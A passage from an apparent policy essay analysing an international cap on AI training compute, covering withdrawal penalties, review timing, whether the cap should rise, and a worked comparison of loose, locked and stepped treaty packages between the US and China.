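V depends on how firmly the agreement binds everyone else, so letting countries leave without penalty isn't a solution. If the other side can leave freely or have the cap raised on request, its promise is worth little. Every country would then be willing to sign, but the agreement would do almost nothing. Penalties for leaving are therefore useful up to the point where they start to deter important countries from joining.

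The political scientist Barbara Koremenos argues that governments often handle this kind of uncertainty with limited terms and opportunities to renegotiate. A government that doesn't know how a treaty will affect it can accept a few years of restrictions more easily than permanent ones. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, took effect in 1970 with a 25-year term, and its members extended it indefinitely in 1995, after they had seen how it worked.

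Members would learn much less in the early years of a headroom cap, because it requires so little of them before it binds. The conferences held every three years under both drafts could easily fall at the wrong time. It would make more sense to schedule the main review for a year or two after the first training run reaches the cap, when governments would know what they were giving up by complying and whether the inspections worked.

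### Should the number ever go up?

The strongest reason to let the cap rise is that larger models could be valuable if people learned to make them safe. MIRI's team, which wants a very low limit, still says that setting one too low would give up a great deal. AI Futures Project adds that capable and trustworthy AIs could help with safety research, so time with them is worth more than the same amount of time with weaker ones. A delay that comes mostly while models are weak uses up political patience when the danger is lowest. Companies might also invest more in safety if succeeding at it could get them permission for a larger training run.

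Under Miotti's draft, the limit is expected to fall as algorithms improve, but an international agency could lift it after finding compelling evidence that superintelligence can be built safely. The draft's limit starts at 10^24 FLOP. *A Narrow Path*, a later plan that Miotti co-wrote, put its ban at 10^27. The two plans differ in other ways, but the number proposed by one of the cap's best-known supporters rose a thousandfold before any government had adopted it.

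Those who think the cap should only fall can point out that a fixed cap already permits steady progress through better methods, and that raising it would add progress from larger runs. A cap set too low is also easier to correct than one set too high, because governments can raise it later but may not be able to undo the release of a dangerous model. MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right response is to brake.

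Evidence of safety will also come from models trained below the cap, and it may not hold for much larger ones. This seems a good reason to raise the cap in small steps rather than never. A developer could show that its safeguards work at the current limit, train a model with three times the compute, and let independent testers study it before anyone goes further. If the cap could only fall, the leader would have no lawful way to do a larger run, however good the evidence became, and would eventually have to choose between accepting that and leaving.

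### One request under three packages

Suppose the cap is 10^28 FLOP and American companies have reached it. The US government asks to raise it to 10^29, while the largest Chinese runs are still 17 months from the current cap. China would not yet gain from an increase, so it could refuse or ask for chips in return. As in the earlier model, the United States values each unit of the natural logarithm of compute at 1, so a tenfold increase is worth ln 10, or about 2.3. Assume the United States also ignores the harm larger Chinese models would do to it later. The values for the losses from leaving the agreement are invented, but their order follows from the rules.

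| | Loose package | Locked package | Stepped package |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful increases | Any size, if both governments agree | None | About 3.2 times a year at most, if independent testers and both governments approve |
| Notice | 4 months | 12 months | 12 months, starting only after the cap binds |
| Chips | No limits | Both governments must keep renewing permission | Limits on production and the size of sites |
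| Cost of leaving | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Net gain from leaving for a tenfold run | 0.3 | −5.7 | −2.7 |
| If China refuses every increase, the US leaves after | No delay | 3.5 years | 20 months |

Under the loose package, the American threat to leave is only just credible. China can keep the United States in the agreement by accepting a cap of about 1.4 × 10^28, because the United States would then lose more by leaving than it would gain from exceeding the cap. But if the size of the training run American companies want grows fivefold every year, China will have to keep accepting increases at the same rate, and the cap will only delay larger runs by a little over a year.

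In theory, the locked package holds longest. But most of its strength comes from the chip permissions, and if American engineers found a way around them, the cost of leaving might fall back to 2. The United States would then leave at once, because it would have no lawful way to raise the cap. This is also the package the United States would be least likely to sign, and the hardware for it doesn't exist yet.

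Under the stepped package, the United States gets roughly a third of the compute it asked for if the testers approve, and can apply for the rest a year later. If they approved a step every year, the gap between the cap and the training run the United States wanted would grow slowly enough to keep it in the agreement for more than eight years. If China vetoed every step, the United States would leave after 20 months. China would therefore have a good reason to approve increases that the testers supported, and could refuse the others for a while without driving the United States out.

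These results depend heavily on how much governments want larger models. If American officials valued them twice as highly, the United States would leave within about six weeks of a refusal under the stepped package and within about a year under the locked package. No voting rule would make much difference by then.

The stepped package still looks the most promising, because a leading country might sign it and could benefit from it without leaving. Like the others, it can't stop the two governments from rewriting the treaty together. But if the testers refused to approve an increase, both governments would have to overrule them publicly, which is harder to defend than a routine vote.
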